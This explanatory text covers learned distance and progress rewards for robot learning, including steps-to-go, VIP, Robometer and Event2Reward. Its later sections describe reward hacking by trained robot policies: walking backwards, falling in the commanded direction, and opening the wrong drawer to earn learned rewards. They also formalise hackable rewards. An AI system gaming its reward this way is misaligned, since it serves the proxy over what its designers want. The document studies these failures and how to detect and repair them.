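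METRA would not have this particular preference, because the glass falls in a few steps, which limits how far apart the map can place the whole glass and the broken one. But METRA's reward doesn't discourage the robot from breaking the glass on the way to somewhere distant. Harm that takes many steps, such as emptying a cupboard onto the floor, could earn a large reward.

The skill-discovery experiments described here all took place in simulation, where a reset undoes any damage. Bae and colleagues list safety among the obstacles to using TLDR on real robots and suggest combining it with methods that learn to avoid unsafe actions. Such a method could keep the robot away from the glass, but the robot would still choose the empty corridor over the light switch. Changing that requires information about what people find useful, which RGSD takes from recorded movements.

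## Learning steps-to-go from demonstrations and video

A DDL agent learns distances from its own practice, so at first it has data only on how long its own wandering takes. Recordings of people completing a task give it a better start because they contain states that the agent would take a long time to find. They also show what people want done, which the agent can't learn by searching for distant states. If a recording ends in success at step T, the frame at step t is T − t steps from success, so no one has to label it. A model trained on many such frames can predict *steps-to-go*, the number of steps left until the robot achieves a stated goal, which can be a written instruction instead of a state.

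Steps-to-go also describes the demonstrator's behavior rather than the agent's current policy. A model can therefore learn it once, whereas a dynamical distance goes out of date as the agent improves.

### Imitation followed by practice

Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, used steps-to-go to train robots in two stages. They started with PaLI, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters that had learned from images and text but not from robots. In the first stage, they trained it on demonstrations. From the camera images and an instruction such as "move the blue cube to the green star", it learned to predict the demonstrator's next action and the number of steps the demonstrator still needed. The loss for the number of steps is

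L = −E[ log p(t′ − t | oₜ, g) ]

where oₜ is what the robot observes at step t, g is the goal, and t′ is the step at which the demonstrator achieved it. DDL's network outputs a single number, but this model gives a probability for each possible range of steps. On a block-pushing task, for example, 50 bins cover the range from 0 to 100 steps. The average of this distribution is the steps-to-go, d(o, g).

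The distribution can show uncertainty that the average hides. In a simulated task, a robot's left arm holds a socket while its right arm inserts a peg. In one episode, the gripper dropped the peg just before insertion. Within one frame, the prediction changed from a narrow peak near success to several peaks, corresponding to quick and slow recoveries. The training episodes had all ended in success, but their time limit was long enough to allow drops and recoveries.

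In the second stage, the robot practises. Its reward for each step is the predicted decrease,

r = d(oₜ, g) − d(oₜ₊₁, g)

If the model predicts 40 remaining steps before an action and 38 after it, the reward is 2. The episode ends when the model predicts very few remaining steps, when time runs out, or when a person stops it. Without the rule for low predictions, much of the data would show the robot resting at its goal. Ghasemipour and colleagues found this rule significantly more reliable than training the model to classify success directly.

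They kept two copies of the first-stage model. One stayed frozen and supplied the rewards and the success signal. The other became the policy and learned from practice through REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it. After every 16 updates, the program discarded its experience and collected more. This is the reverse of DDL, which needs recent data for its distance but can train its policy on old data.

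### Why the reward favours familiar states

To see what this reward encourages, let V(s) = −d(s, g). This is the demonstrator's value function when every step outside the goal has a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. Adding and subtracting γV(s′) gives

r = V(s′) − V(s) = (1 − γ)V(s′) + [γV(s′) − V(s)]

The part in square brackets is a potential-based shaping bonus, which leaves the best policy unchanged. The rest, (1 − γ)V(s′), is a penalty proportional to the steps-to-go. With γ = 0.9, the value used in the experiments, the penalty at each step is a tenth of the predicted distance. Apart from its scale, this penalty is DDL's reward with the demonstrator's travel times in place of the agent's own.

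The discounted total for an episode also includes the predicted distance at its start. This term acts as a *baseline*, an amount that makes returns from different starting points easier to compare, which reduces the noise in REINFORCE's updates. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore did not have to train a separate value function.

They conclude that practice makes the robot more efficient than the demonstrator while keeping it near states in which the demonstrator performed well. This can also keep the robot away from a faster route. Suppose a familiar route takes five steps, with 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps to go after each. A narrow passage takes only two steps, but demonstrators fumbled there and needed another 10 steps on average from its midpoint. The discounted penalties are

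familiar route: 0.1 × (4 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 2 + 0.729 × 1) ≈ 0.90

passage: 0.1 × 10 = 1.00

The robot therefore learns to take the five-step route, even if it could get through the passage without trouble.

The reward does not require the robot to copy the demonstrator's actions, though. In a small simulation, Ghasemipour and colleagues made demonstrations that deliberately visited five waypoints before heading for the goal. A policy trained to imitate them reproduced the detours, but after practice it took nearly direct routes.

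### Results on real and simulated robots

The main experiments used LanguageTable, in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks around a table. The first and last rows of this results table are from real robots.

| Task | Success before practice | Success after practice | Amount of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing one block to another | 62–63% | 87–88% | About 20 hours, three or four robots |
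| The same task in simulation, after training on real recordings | 22% | 59% | 3% extra episodes |
| Pushing a banana to a stated place | 63% | 85% | About 8 hours, two robots |

On the real block task, Ghasemipour and colleagues tried models trained on 20% and 80% of the demonstrations. Before practice, both succeeded about 62–63% of the time, so quadrupling the demonstrations hardly helped imitation. Practice then added about 3% as many block-to-block episodes as the full demonstration set contained, which was about 15% more data for the model trained on 20%. In simulation, adding 10% more robot time for practice raised success from 45% to 75%, while using eight times as many demonstrations raised it only to 60%.

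Practice also required little human labour. One person watched all the robots, put back blocks that fell off the table, and reshuffled the blocks if they had not moved around for several minutes. Nobody labelled successes or assigned rewards.

The banana was a harder test because the robot recordings contained no bananas. A banana tends to spin when the arm pushes it in the wrong place, and the robot learned to push it at the middle or the tips. The policy already succeeded 63% of the time before this practice, partly because it had practised with blocks. The reward model had not been trained on the task either, but its predictions were good enough to improve the policy.

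This ability seems to depend on pretraining. In the simulated block task, Ghasemipour and colleagues always started with a policy based on the full PaLI model and changed only the model that supplied the rewards. Rewards from full PaLI worked best, followed by those from a version whose image and language parts had been trained separately, and then those from a version that started from random weights. Full PaLI trained on 20% of the demonstrations outperformed the separately trained version with 80%. The randomly initialised model gave erratic results and hardly any improvement when demonstrations were scarce.

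The peg task showed a limit of learning rewards from images. The peg had to reach the end of the socket, which none of the four cameras could see, so Ghasemipour and colleagues added a small bonus when the simulator reported full insertion. A physical robot would need some other sensor to trigger the bonus. With 5,000 recorded episodes and 2,500 practice episodes, the simulated robot did better than one that imitated 10,000 episodes and about as well as one that imitated 15,000. Ghasemipour and colleagues also built a physical version of the task, but the project ended before the robot could finish practicing on it.

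The robot's success rate also sometimes peaked and then fell, even though it was still training on the same reward.

### Distances from human video

Demonstrations on a robot are expensive, while videos of people are plentiful. *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* (Ma, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) introduced VIP, a method that learns a distance from Ego4D, a large collection of human videos. These videos do not record actions in a form that a robot could copy, so VIP learns a value function from pairs of consecutive frames, which requires no action labels.

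VIP converts each frame into a vector. A frame's value is the negative Euclidean distance between its vector and that of the goal frame, which is the last frame of the clip. Training pulls the vectors of the first and last frames together and uses a bootstrapped update, with a reward of −1 per step, to relate each frame's distance from the goal to the next frame's. The distance to the goal then tends to shrink smoothly over the clip.

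A robot can use the trained network without training it further. Given an image of the goal, the network rewards the robot for each decrease in distance to it. Ma, Sodhani and colleagues split this reward into a core reward and a shaping bonus, as Ghasemipour and colleagues did three years later. A standard planning algorithm using VIP's rewards solved about 30% of the test tasks, and about 45% when it had more time to search. The other pretrained networks did worse with more search, because the planner exploited errors in their rewards.

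Most of the tasks remained unsolved, but VIP had never trained on robot data. Its distance is also the same in both directions.

### Including failed attempts

When steps-to-go is learned only from successes, a state from which the robot never recovers has no label, as with a dynamical distance. π∗0.6, a robot model from the company Physical Intelligence, also learns from failures (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025). People mark each episode as a success or a failure. Each step then has a reward of −1 except the last, which has a reward of 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure.

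The value network predicts the sum of the remaining rewards. In a successful episode, this sum is the negative of the number of steps left. Because some tasks take much longer than others, Amin and colleagues divide the values by the maximum episode length for each task, so they lie between −1 and 0. If that maximum is 200 seconds, a value of −0.25 can mean that success is 50 seconds away, or that it is nearer but less certain.

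The network learns from complete episodes, without bootstrapping. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that an off-policy Q-function would be better in principle, but they found their method simple and highly reliable.

The program uses the value network to judge each action by its *advantage*, which is the decrease in predicted steps-to-go minus the number of steps that passed. It does not give the robot the decrease itself as a reward. If the prediction falls from 400 steps to 340 while 50 steps pass, the advantage is 60 − 50 = 10. If the robot waits for 50 steps and the prediction stays at 400, the advantage is −50. Ghasemipour and colleagues' reward would not directly penalize the same wait.

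During training, the policy receives each action with a text label showing whether its advantage was above a threshold. It learns from actions with either label, and when the robot is working, the program gives the policy the above-threshold label. Amin and colleagues trained the model to make espresso, fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. On espresso and varied laundry, training on data from the robot's own attempts more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success was above 90% on every task except varied laundry.

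Some of this improvement may have come from human corrections, which the program always labelled as good. But the method also worked without them. On a T-shirt and shorts task, two rounds of autonomous practice raised completions per hour by 50%. In another test, a shirt counted as folded only if its collar was centred and faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

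### When elapsed time is mistaken for progress

A *progress reward model* scores how far a task has advanced, usually from images and an instruction. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) describes many such models that learn from the order of frames in successful recordings. A common label for frame t of a recording with T frames is t/T. Like steps-to-go, this label assumes that later frames are closer to success.

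A pause in the demonstration can make the label misleading. Suppose a demonstrator walks from cell 1 to cell 7 of the corridor but waits for six steps in cell 2. The trip takes 12 steps, and cell 2 gets labels from 1/12 to 7/12. A model given only the current cell learns an average progress of 0.33 for cell 2 and 0.67 for cell 3, although these cells are only a sixth and a third of the way along the route. A model given the whole video so far could learn that each step of waiting adds 1/12 to progress, and would then reward a robot for standing still.

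Other behaviour causes similar trouble:

- When a demonstrator drops an object and tries again, the labels keep rising during the fall and the second attempt.
- When a robot has to move several objects, picking up the second looks almost the same as picking up the first. A model without memory may give both the same score.
- When a cup slips back onto the table, the robot has lost progress, but a model that has learned to follow the clock may report a gain.

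Large datasets correct some of these errors. A dropped peg usually takes longer to insert than one in the gripper, so the average steps-to-go rises after a drop, as it did in Ghasemipour and colleagues' example. But this requires recordings in which someone dropped the peg and recovered, and robots in training make many mistakes that skilled demonstrators never make.

Even a model that was not trained to estimate progress can base its estimates on the order of the frames instead of their content. In *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the frames of a robot video in order and asked how complete the task was in each. The answers tended to rise in a straight line whether the robot succeeded or failed. Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), shuffles the frames so that the model has to judge progress from the content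 of each image. It leaves the first frame in place, because many videos look just as plausible backwards, and asks for a completion percentage for every other frame.

The metric was *value-order correlation*, which compares the order of the predicted values with the true order of the frames. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. On 250 difficult two-handed tasks, the median score was only 0.12, but one worked example of the same task raised it to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task also helped as examples.

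GVL's scores could improve a policy when they were good enough. Ma, Hejna and colleagues trained policies to imitate demonstrations on seven real tasks, giving more weight to actions followed by a rise in the predicted value. These policies succeeded more often than ordinary imitation on four tasks, less often on two and equally often on one. The two tasks with lower success rates also had the lowest correlations, 0.09 and 0.19, apparently because the camera did not show enough detail. With only ten trials per task, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

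If the frames arrive in order, a model can score a perfect 1 on value-order correlation just by counting them. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore also tested whether models ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts correctly. It used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when every pair is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. Without ties, a score of 0.64 means that 82% of pairs are in the right order.

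Liang and colleagues compared their model, Robometer, with several others on 976 recordings that none of the models had trained on. The others included RoboReward, which scores attempts from 1 to 5, and Robo-Dopamine, which estimates the progress between pairs of frames.

| Model | Correlation with time in successful attempts | Ranking of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GVL, using GPT-5 mini | 0.21 | 0.19 |
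| Robo-Dopamine, without its usual goal image | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward, larger version | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward, smaller version | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Robometer, with comparisons of videos | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Robometer, with comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The three versions of Robometer have almost the same correlation with time (first column), but the third version ranks attempts far better than the first version does. A high correlation with time is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise failure. Robo-Dopamine might have done better with the goal image it was designed to use.

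### Teaching a model about setbacks

Playing part of a successful recording backwards can teach a model that progress can fall. If a clip runs forward to frame 8 and then back to frame 5, its progress labels rise and then fall. Robometer and the earlier ReWiND both use this method. It needs no new recordings, but a reversed clip contains only states from the original. A reversed video of a robot lifting a cup shows the cup going smoothly back to the table, not falling over and rolling away.

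Robometer also learns from real failures, where the progress in each frame is hard to label. Liang and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the model two videos and training it to predict which attempt went better. It should rank a successful attempt above a failed one at the same task, and a video of the right task above a video of the wrong one. Every frame in a wrong-task video has a progress label of zero.

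On a real robot, Robometer's rewards raised success on a simple task from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes, compared with 55% for RoboReward. On a two-stage task, success was 70% with Robometer and 20% with RoboReward. RoboReward often gave its highest score when the robot picked up the wrong object, which ended the episode early and reinforced the mistake.

Stage labels are more specific than comparisons of whole videos, which do not show when an attempt went wrong. SARM, for example, ties its progress scores to annotated stages of a task, so a long pause within one stage cannot raise the score to the next stage. *Grana* (2026) also resets progress within a stage after a failed attempt. In one recording, a robot building a toy aeroplane has finished six of nine subtasks and is inserting a screw. If p is its progress on the screw, its progress on the whole task is (6 + p)/9.

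The first attempt fails after 8.33 seconds. In earlier trials, the latest failures came just before 95% progress, a level the fastest attempts reached in about 9 seconds. The label just before the failure is therefore

p = 0.95 × 8.33/9 ≈ 0.88

which puts the whole task at 0.76. Resetting p to zero would lower that to 0.67. Elapsed time still determines the labels within an attempt, but time spent on a failed attempt no longer counts towards the next.

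In *Event2Reward* (October 2026), Nie, Fan and colleagues avoid assigning a number to the setback. After a cup slips from the gripper, it is hard to say how much progress remains, but there is clearly less than just before. They annotated such events in a dataset curated from about 100,000 raw robot recordings. The events include stalls, losses of progress with or without recovery, and failed attempts that never got beyond a certain point. GPT-5.6 Sol and human annotators labelled the recordings independently, and a third party settled disagreements. The model and the humans agreed on the main category for 88% of one set of 8,146 recordings.

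Event2Reward still learns from elapsed time in successful recordings without setbacks. In the others, it learns only which of two moments should have the higher score. For a drop followed by a recovery, the loss is

ℓ = max(0, p − min(pₐ, pᵣ) + m)²

where p is the predicted progress after the drop, pₐ the progress before it, pᵣ the progress after the recovery, and m a safety margin. Suppose pₐ is 0.6, pᵣ is 0.7 and m is 0.1. A prediction of 0.65 after the drop gives a loss of 0.15², or 0.0225, and the loss disappears once the prediction is 0.5 or lower. For a stall, the model has to keep its score roughly level.

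The robot receives a reward for completing the task, plus a bonus equal to the discounted change in predicted progress. Because this bonus is potential-based, wrong predictions cannot change which policy is best, but they can slow learning by rewarding the action that lost the cup.

### Accurate estimates and useful rewards

Zhang, Wu and colleagues warn that a reward can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate estimate of progress can still be unsuitable for controlling a robot. The estimate may be too noisy, change too rarely, or take a large model too long to produce. Speed matters less in Ghasemipour and colleagues' system because it calculates rewards after each episode.

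Nie and colleagues' experiments illustrate both problems. They trained three versions of a progress model and measured how often each correctly ordered moments before and after an unrecovered setback, as well as the average difference between its highest and lowest scores in a recording. The last column shows average success over training on four simulated tasks. For the version trained on events alone, they report only that it did worse than the combined version on every task.

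| Training | Correct order | Range of scores | Policy's average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 42% | 0.59 | 19.6% |
| Events only | 59% | 0.002 | Below the combined version |
| Both | 54% | 0.51 | 36.7% |

The version trained on events alone ordered the moments best, but its scores were so close together that the resulting bonuses were tiny. The combined version was a much better reward, although it made slightly more ordering errors and got nearly half the comparisons wrong. Comparisons of whole videos, the kind Robometer uses, did not help in this test, with average success of 19.4% when they replaced the events.

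The full comparison covered 40 tasks in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completion only | 36.8 | 47.4 | 66.4 | 26.8 |
| With Robo-Dopamine | 36.7 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 31.7 |
| With Robometer | 34.0 | 60.6 | 56.4 | 40.9 |
| With Event2Reward | 46.9 | 72.2 | 76.3 | 54.6 |

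Robometer and Robo-Dopamine helped on two groups but not on the other two, and Robometer lowered success on the Goal tasks by 10 percentage points. A model that tracks successful recordings well can therefore still slow a robot's learning.

On real robots, after 30 minutes of training, Event2Reward achieved 60.0% success on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for Robometer and 23.3% for a reward for task completion alone. On three easier tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%.

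Training on the large collection of annotated recordings contributed only a small part of this lead. When Nie and colleagues skipped that stage, success on the Object tasks fell from 72.2% to 70.1%, still well above Robometer's 60.6%. Both versions had learned from events in a few recordings of the target tasks, but they also used a newer base model than Robometer, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap came from the events. Adding events for a new task took little time on the real robots, where a person annotated five flawed attempts per task in about one minute.

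## Unintended behaviour under learned distance rewards

With a learned distance, a designer no longer has to work out by hand how far each state is from the goal. But someone still has to describe the goal, and the agent still looks for whatever behaviour earns the most reward. Much of the specification problem therefore moves to the goal description and the learned estimate, where flaws can do the same harm as a badly written formula.

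### Goals that contain too much or too little

A camera image is an easy goal to supply, but it records everything in view. A photo of a block on its target also shows the arm's position, the light from the window and a nearby mug. A temporal distance gives little weight to the arm's position, as in LEXA's block-moving tasks, but it can't do the same for things the robot can't change, such as the light. If someone takes the photo at noon and the robot practises in the evening, no episode goes from an evening image to a noon image, so the network's output for that pair is unreliable.

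According to Zhang and colleagues' survey of progress reward models, differences in viewpoint, the robot's body, object appearance and scene layout can disrupt a reward based on a goal image. A written instruction avoids most of these problems but leaves out physical detail, which matters more as tasks get longer.

A goal can also contain too little information for the agent to learn from, as happened in the two arm tasks where ChronoSRL did poorly. Bohlinger and Peters used only the object's position as the goal, so the arm had usually "reached" a relabelled goal before it touched the object. Such examples don't show that moving the gripper towards the object is progress.

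In the arm tasks, 3 to 4% of the relabelled examples had a travel time above zero, compared with 9 to 34% in the walking and maze tasks. Agents trained with ChronoSRL or survival reinforcement learning spent fewer than 100 steps per episode at the goal, while those trained with contrastive methods spent several hundred.

Bohlinger and Peters suggest adding the gripper's position to the goal, since the gripper approaches the object long before the object moves. They have not tested this, and it would bring back a mild form of the problem with images, because a person who cares only about the object would also have to say where the gripper should end up. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* proposes randomly varying which parts of the goal count during training, which might avoid this problem. The agent could then practise on goals that include the gripper and later receive requests that leave it out.

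### Arriving in the wrong way

Even a well-chosen goal does not specify how the agent should reach it, and a reward based on distance in time steps favours the fastest way. Bohlinger and Peters observed the effects of this when they trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot, on tasks closer to real robotics than the usual mazes.

In one task, the robot had to reach a position one to five metres away, and ChronoSRL learned to walk there backwards. The goal included a heading, which pointed from the start towards the target, but it applied only on arrival. Even then, by the paper's formula, a robot standing exactly on the target could face up to 113 degrees away from the requested heading and still count as having arrived.

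In another task, the goal was a velocity instead of a place. Contrastive reinforcement learning, with or without action sequences, learned to fall over in the commanded direction. A falling robot briefly moves the right way, but these episodes ended after 32 to 41 of a possible 1,000 steps. All the methods added their actions to a built-in trotting movement, and a robot using only that movement stayed up longer, for 54 steps.

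To discourage such behaviour, ChronoSRL counts costly steps as extra time. If an arrival takes τ steps and step t has a cost cₜ, training uses the adjusted time

τ + λ Σ cₜ

where λ sets how many steps of delay one unit of cost is worth. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 100 steps with jerky movements or in 120 steps with smooth ones. If the jerky steps have an average cost of 0.05 and λ is 10, the jerky route counts as 100 + 10 × 0.05 × 100 = 150 steps, and the smooth route becomes the shorter one. The rest of the method can stay as it is, because all its training targets already count steps. The contrastive methods have no such targets, so they could not use the costs.

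For backward walking, the cost per step is

0.15 × (1 − cos θ) × min(v/0.2, 1)

where θ is the angle between the direction in which the robot moves and the direction it faces, and v is its speed in metres per second. At 0.2 metres per second or more, the cost is 0 for walking forwards, 0.15 for walking sideways and 0.3 for walking backwards. With λ = 10, a backward step therefore counts as four steps. A robot that could back its way to the goal in 100 steps does better to turn round first, as long as turning adds fewer than 300 steps.

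When the robots had to climb onto a box with this cost in place, they flipped over at the edge of any box 4 centimetres high or more, whatever the size of the network. Bohlinger and Peters removed the cost for this task, and the robots then climbed higher boxes, including one of 16 centimetres, mostly backwards. They found by trial and error, as designers of hand-written rewards do, that a rule that improved one task blocked another.

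The other 23 penalty terms also came from a hand-written reward, an existing one for robot locomotion, and kept their original weights. The learned distance replaced the part of that reward that describes the goal, but human designers had still written the part about how a robot should move.

The complete hand-written reward also gave better results on the velocity task. A robot trained on it with PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, missed the commanded forward speed by an average of 0.07 metres per second. Its error was already 0.085 after 500 million steps, the amount of training the other methods had. ChronoSRL's error was about 0.1 to 0.2, and the other self-supervised methods had errors of about 0.3 to 0.6. The PPO robot also did not need the built-in trot. This comparison favours hand-written rewards because speed error is easy to write as a formula, at least in a simulator that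 reports the true speed.

### Lowering the score of unfamiliar states

Like a success classifier, a progress model trained on expert videos may mistakenly give high scores to unfamiliar states, which the robot then learns to seek out. *PROGRESSOR* (Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a correction called *push-back*. Its model estimates progress from the first image of an episode, the current image and an image of the goal. While the robot practises, the program keeps retraining the model to lower its estimates for the robot's own images to 90% of their current value. An estimate of 0.8 would fall to 0.72, then to about 0.65. Further training on the expert videos keeps scores high for images that resemble them.

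Push-back helped considerably in simulated tasks such as opening a door and hammering, but in a simple reaching task the robot's return declined as training went on. Ayalew and colleagues suspect that the robot mastered the task within the first tenth of training, and that push-back then penalised behaviour nearly as good as the expert's.

Tan, Adineera and Kim (2026), in *ProgAgent*, use a different target. Their model predicts progress as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For the robot's own images, training pulls this prediction towards a vague guess with mean 0 and a large standard deviation σ₀. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

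ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + μ²)/(2σ₀²) − ½

With σ₀ = 1, a confident prediction of 0.9 (σ = 0.1) has a penalty of 2.21. If σ rises to 1 while the mean stays at 0.9, the penalty drops to 0.41. Most of the penalty in this example is therefore for confidence. ProgAgent's reward depends only on the mean, so raising σ lowers the penalty without correcting the reward.

When Tan and colleagues removed push-back, their simulated robot did substantially worse at closing a window, the last of three tasks it learned in sequence. They attribute this to false positives, meaning high scores for states without real progress, and to reward hacking. They did not count the false positives, so the experiment shows that push-back helped but not why.

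They also appeal to the shaping theorem, because their reward has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), with estimated progress as the potential Φ. But the theorem protects a separate task reward, and ProgAgent trains on the bonus alone. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

γᵀ Φ(last image) − Φ(first image)

For a given episode length, the robot earns the most reward by ending in the image with the highest score, whether or not that score is accurate.

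Push-back also depends on bad states looking different from expert ones. A failure that closely resembles a success keeps its high score, because training on the expert videos maintains high scores for states that look successful.

### Opening the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how different rewards affect the rate of such failures. They asked a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The initial policy succeeded in 17.2% of episodes, and in another 14.1% it opened the upper drawer further and failed at the requested task. They then continued training the policy with PPO, using different rewards, and counted the outcomes from the simulator's record of the drawers. They also tested the policies trained with two of these rewards on a real robot, running 120 trials for each reward. All figures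 in the table are percentages.

| Reward | Success, simulation | Wrong drawer, simulation | Success, real robot | Wrong drawer, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 17.2 | 14.1 | 10.8 | 8.3 |
| True task completion | 31.1 | 15.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| Robometer's success probability | 27.4 | 25.0 | 17.5 | 24.2 |
| Robometer's progress score, with a cost per step | 22.9 | 25.2 | not tested | not tested |
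| RoboReward | 23.1 | 25.7 | not tested | not tested |

Every learned reward raised the success rate but also made the robot open the wrong drawer far more often, a problem that a developer tracking only the success rate would have missed. This includes the progress score, which is the closest of these rewards to steps-to-go. The true completion signal hardly changed how often the robot opened the wrong drawer.

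Testing Robometer beforehand would not have revealed the problem either. When a success and a failure were picked at random from the initial policy's episodes, the success scored higher 85% of the time. This figure was high because five out of six failures did not involve the wrong drawer, and most of those made little progress and scored low. When the failure was a wrong-drawer episode, the success scored higher only 54% of the time, close to chance. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to episodes in which the robot opened the middle one.

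In an earlier test by Liang and colleagues, by contrast, all 18 episodes that Robometer labelled as successes during a robot's practice were real successes. They counted an episode as a success when Robometer's estimated probability was above 0.6. Luo and colleagues found that the same threshold accepted 73% of the successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures in one set of drawer episodes, so Robometer's reliability on one task gives little assurance that it will be reliable on another.

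### Predicting the failure before training

Wrong-drawer episodes became more common even though they scored slightly lower on average than successes (0.61 compared with 0.64). They only had to score higher than the behaviour they replaced. If training maximises the reward minus β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, the best policy multiplies each behaviour's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is that behaviour's reward, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

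In the drawer task, the average score over all episodes was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for failures other than wrong-drawer episodes. If β = 0.5 and every episode had the average score of its group, successes would rise from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer episodes would rise from 14% to 23%, and other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. The measured results with Robometer were 27%, 25% and 48%, respectively.

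A developer can test for this before any training by running the initial policy, labelling each outcome, scoring the episodes with the reward model, and checking whether the wrong-object episodes score higher on average than the episodes they would replace. Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 episodes for this test, compared with 5,040 for a single training run. If there is no simulator to supply the labels, a person can label the outcomes by watching the videos.

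The test gave the right answer in all nine studies, including seven where the prediction was made in advance. Four of those seven involved stacking a red cube on a block, with a second cube as a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacks of the decoy replaced stacks of the target. Robometer tended to score stacks higher when the cube came from one position. With a similar red decoy in that position, training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69%. When the two cubes swapped places, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose to 88%.

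Once the test has flagged a reward, gentler training only slows the damage. Luo and colleagues repaired the reward by changing the images it scores. After each simulated episode, the program returns every object not named in the instruction to its starting position, then renders and scores new images. Opening the upper drawer then earns nothing, because the new images show it closed. With this reward, wrong-cube stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% for ordinary Robometer. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any other object moved, failed on the drawer task because successful episodes often nudged the other drawers too.

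The repair needs a simulator, and the test needs a person or system that can recognise the failure. These requirements are consistent with the findings of *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026). *No Free Checker* compared about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and found that judgements become less trustworthy as they require fewer resources, come earlier and are made more often. A learned distance scores every image using almost no resources, while a person who watches 120 videos makes far fewer judgements but can tell one drawer from another.

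### Tasks that are not about arriving

Better distance estimates don't help when the task has no goal state to reach, as with jogging on the spot. Ayalew and colleagues say their progress model is unsuitable for cyclic tasks because it assumes that progress rises steadily from start to finish.

Even when a task has a goal, specifying that goal doesn't rank most behaviour. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but doesn't distinguish an agent that walks into the fire from one that never leaves the start. Neither agent reaches the goal, so a temporal distance to the goal doesn't distinguish them either.

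They mainly ask which tasks can be expressed by a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The negative of a learned distance to a fixed goal is one example. They consider three definitions of a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of individual episodes. A ranking of episodes can include preferences about how the agent reaches a goal, such as getting there safely within 30 steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within 20. For each definition, they prove that there are tasks no Markov reward can express.

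One such task on a grid is "always move in the same direction", where any of the four directions will do. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why. A Markov reward in effect marks certain actions as best in each state, and a policy is optimal if it always picks one of them. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both among the best actions in every state. An agent that alternates between them is therefore optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

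Abel and colleagues found such tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small environments, and some of the sets had no matching reward. They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. Enlarging the state often solves the problem. For example, if the state includes the direction of the agent's first move, a reward can penalise every departure from it. But the designer has to know what the agent should remember, and a state that contains the whole history soon becomes too large to learn from.

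### When the faster route breaks something

Avoiding side effects is easier to express in a reward than consistency is, because the reward can include a penalty for each kind of damage. But a distance reward contains no such penalty unless someone adds it. Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 4 steps on a route that knocks over a vase, or in 8 steps on one that avoids it. The table also includes a robot that wastes 3 steps before taking the short route. The last two columns show how a person would judge each result if they thought the vase was worth 10 steps of delay, or only 2.

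| Behaviour | −1 per step | Vase worth 10 steps | Vase worth 2 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, breaks the vase | −4 | −14 | −6 |
| Three wasted steps, then the short route | −7 | −17 | −9 |
| Long route, vase intact | −8 | −8 | −8 |

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

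J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If the vase is worth 10 steps, the step count is clearly hackable, because the short route gets a higher return under it but the person prefers the long route. If the vase is worth only 2 steps, the short route is better under both rewards, but the pair is still hackable. Under the step count, the robot that wastes three steps gets a higher return than the one that takes the long route, while the person prefers the one that takes the long route.

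Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost unavoidable. If a policy may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them treats all policies as equal. This holds even among policies that are nearly optimal under the stated reward. With a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs exist. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to a reward that captures everything people value, but they warn against reading too much into such a strict definition. A hackable reward need not cause harm in practice. In the example with the cheap vase, a well-trained robot takes the short route without wasting steps, which is also what the person wants.

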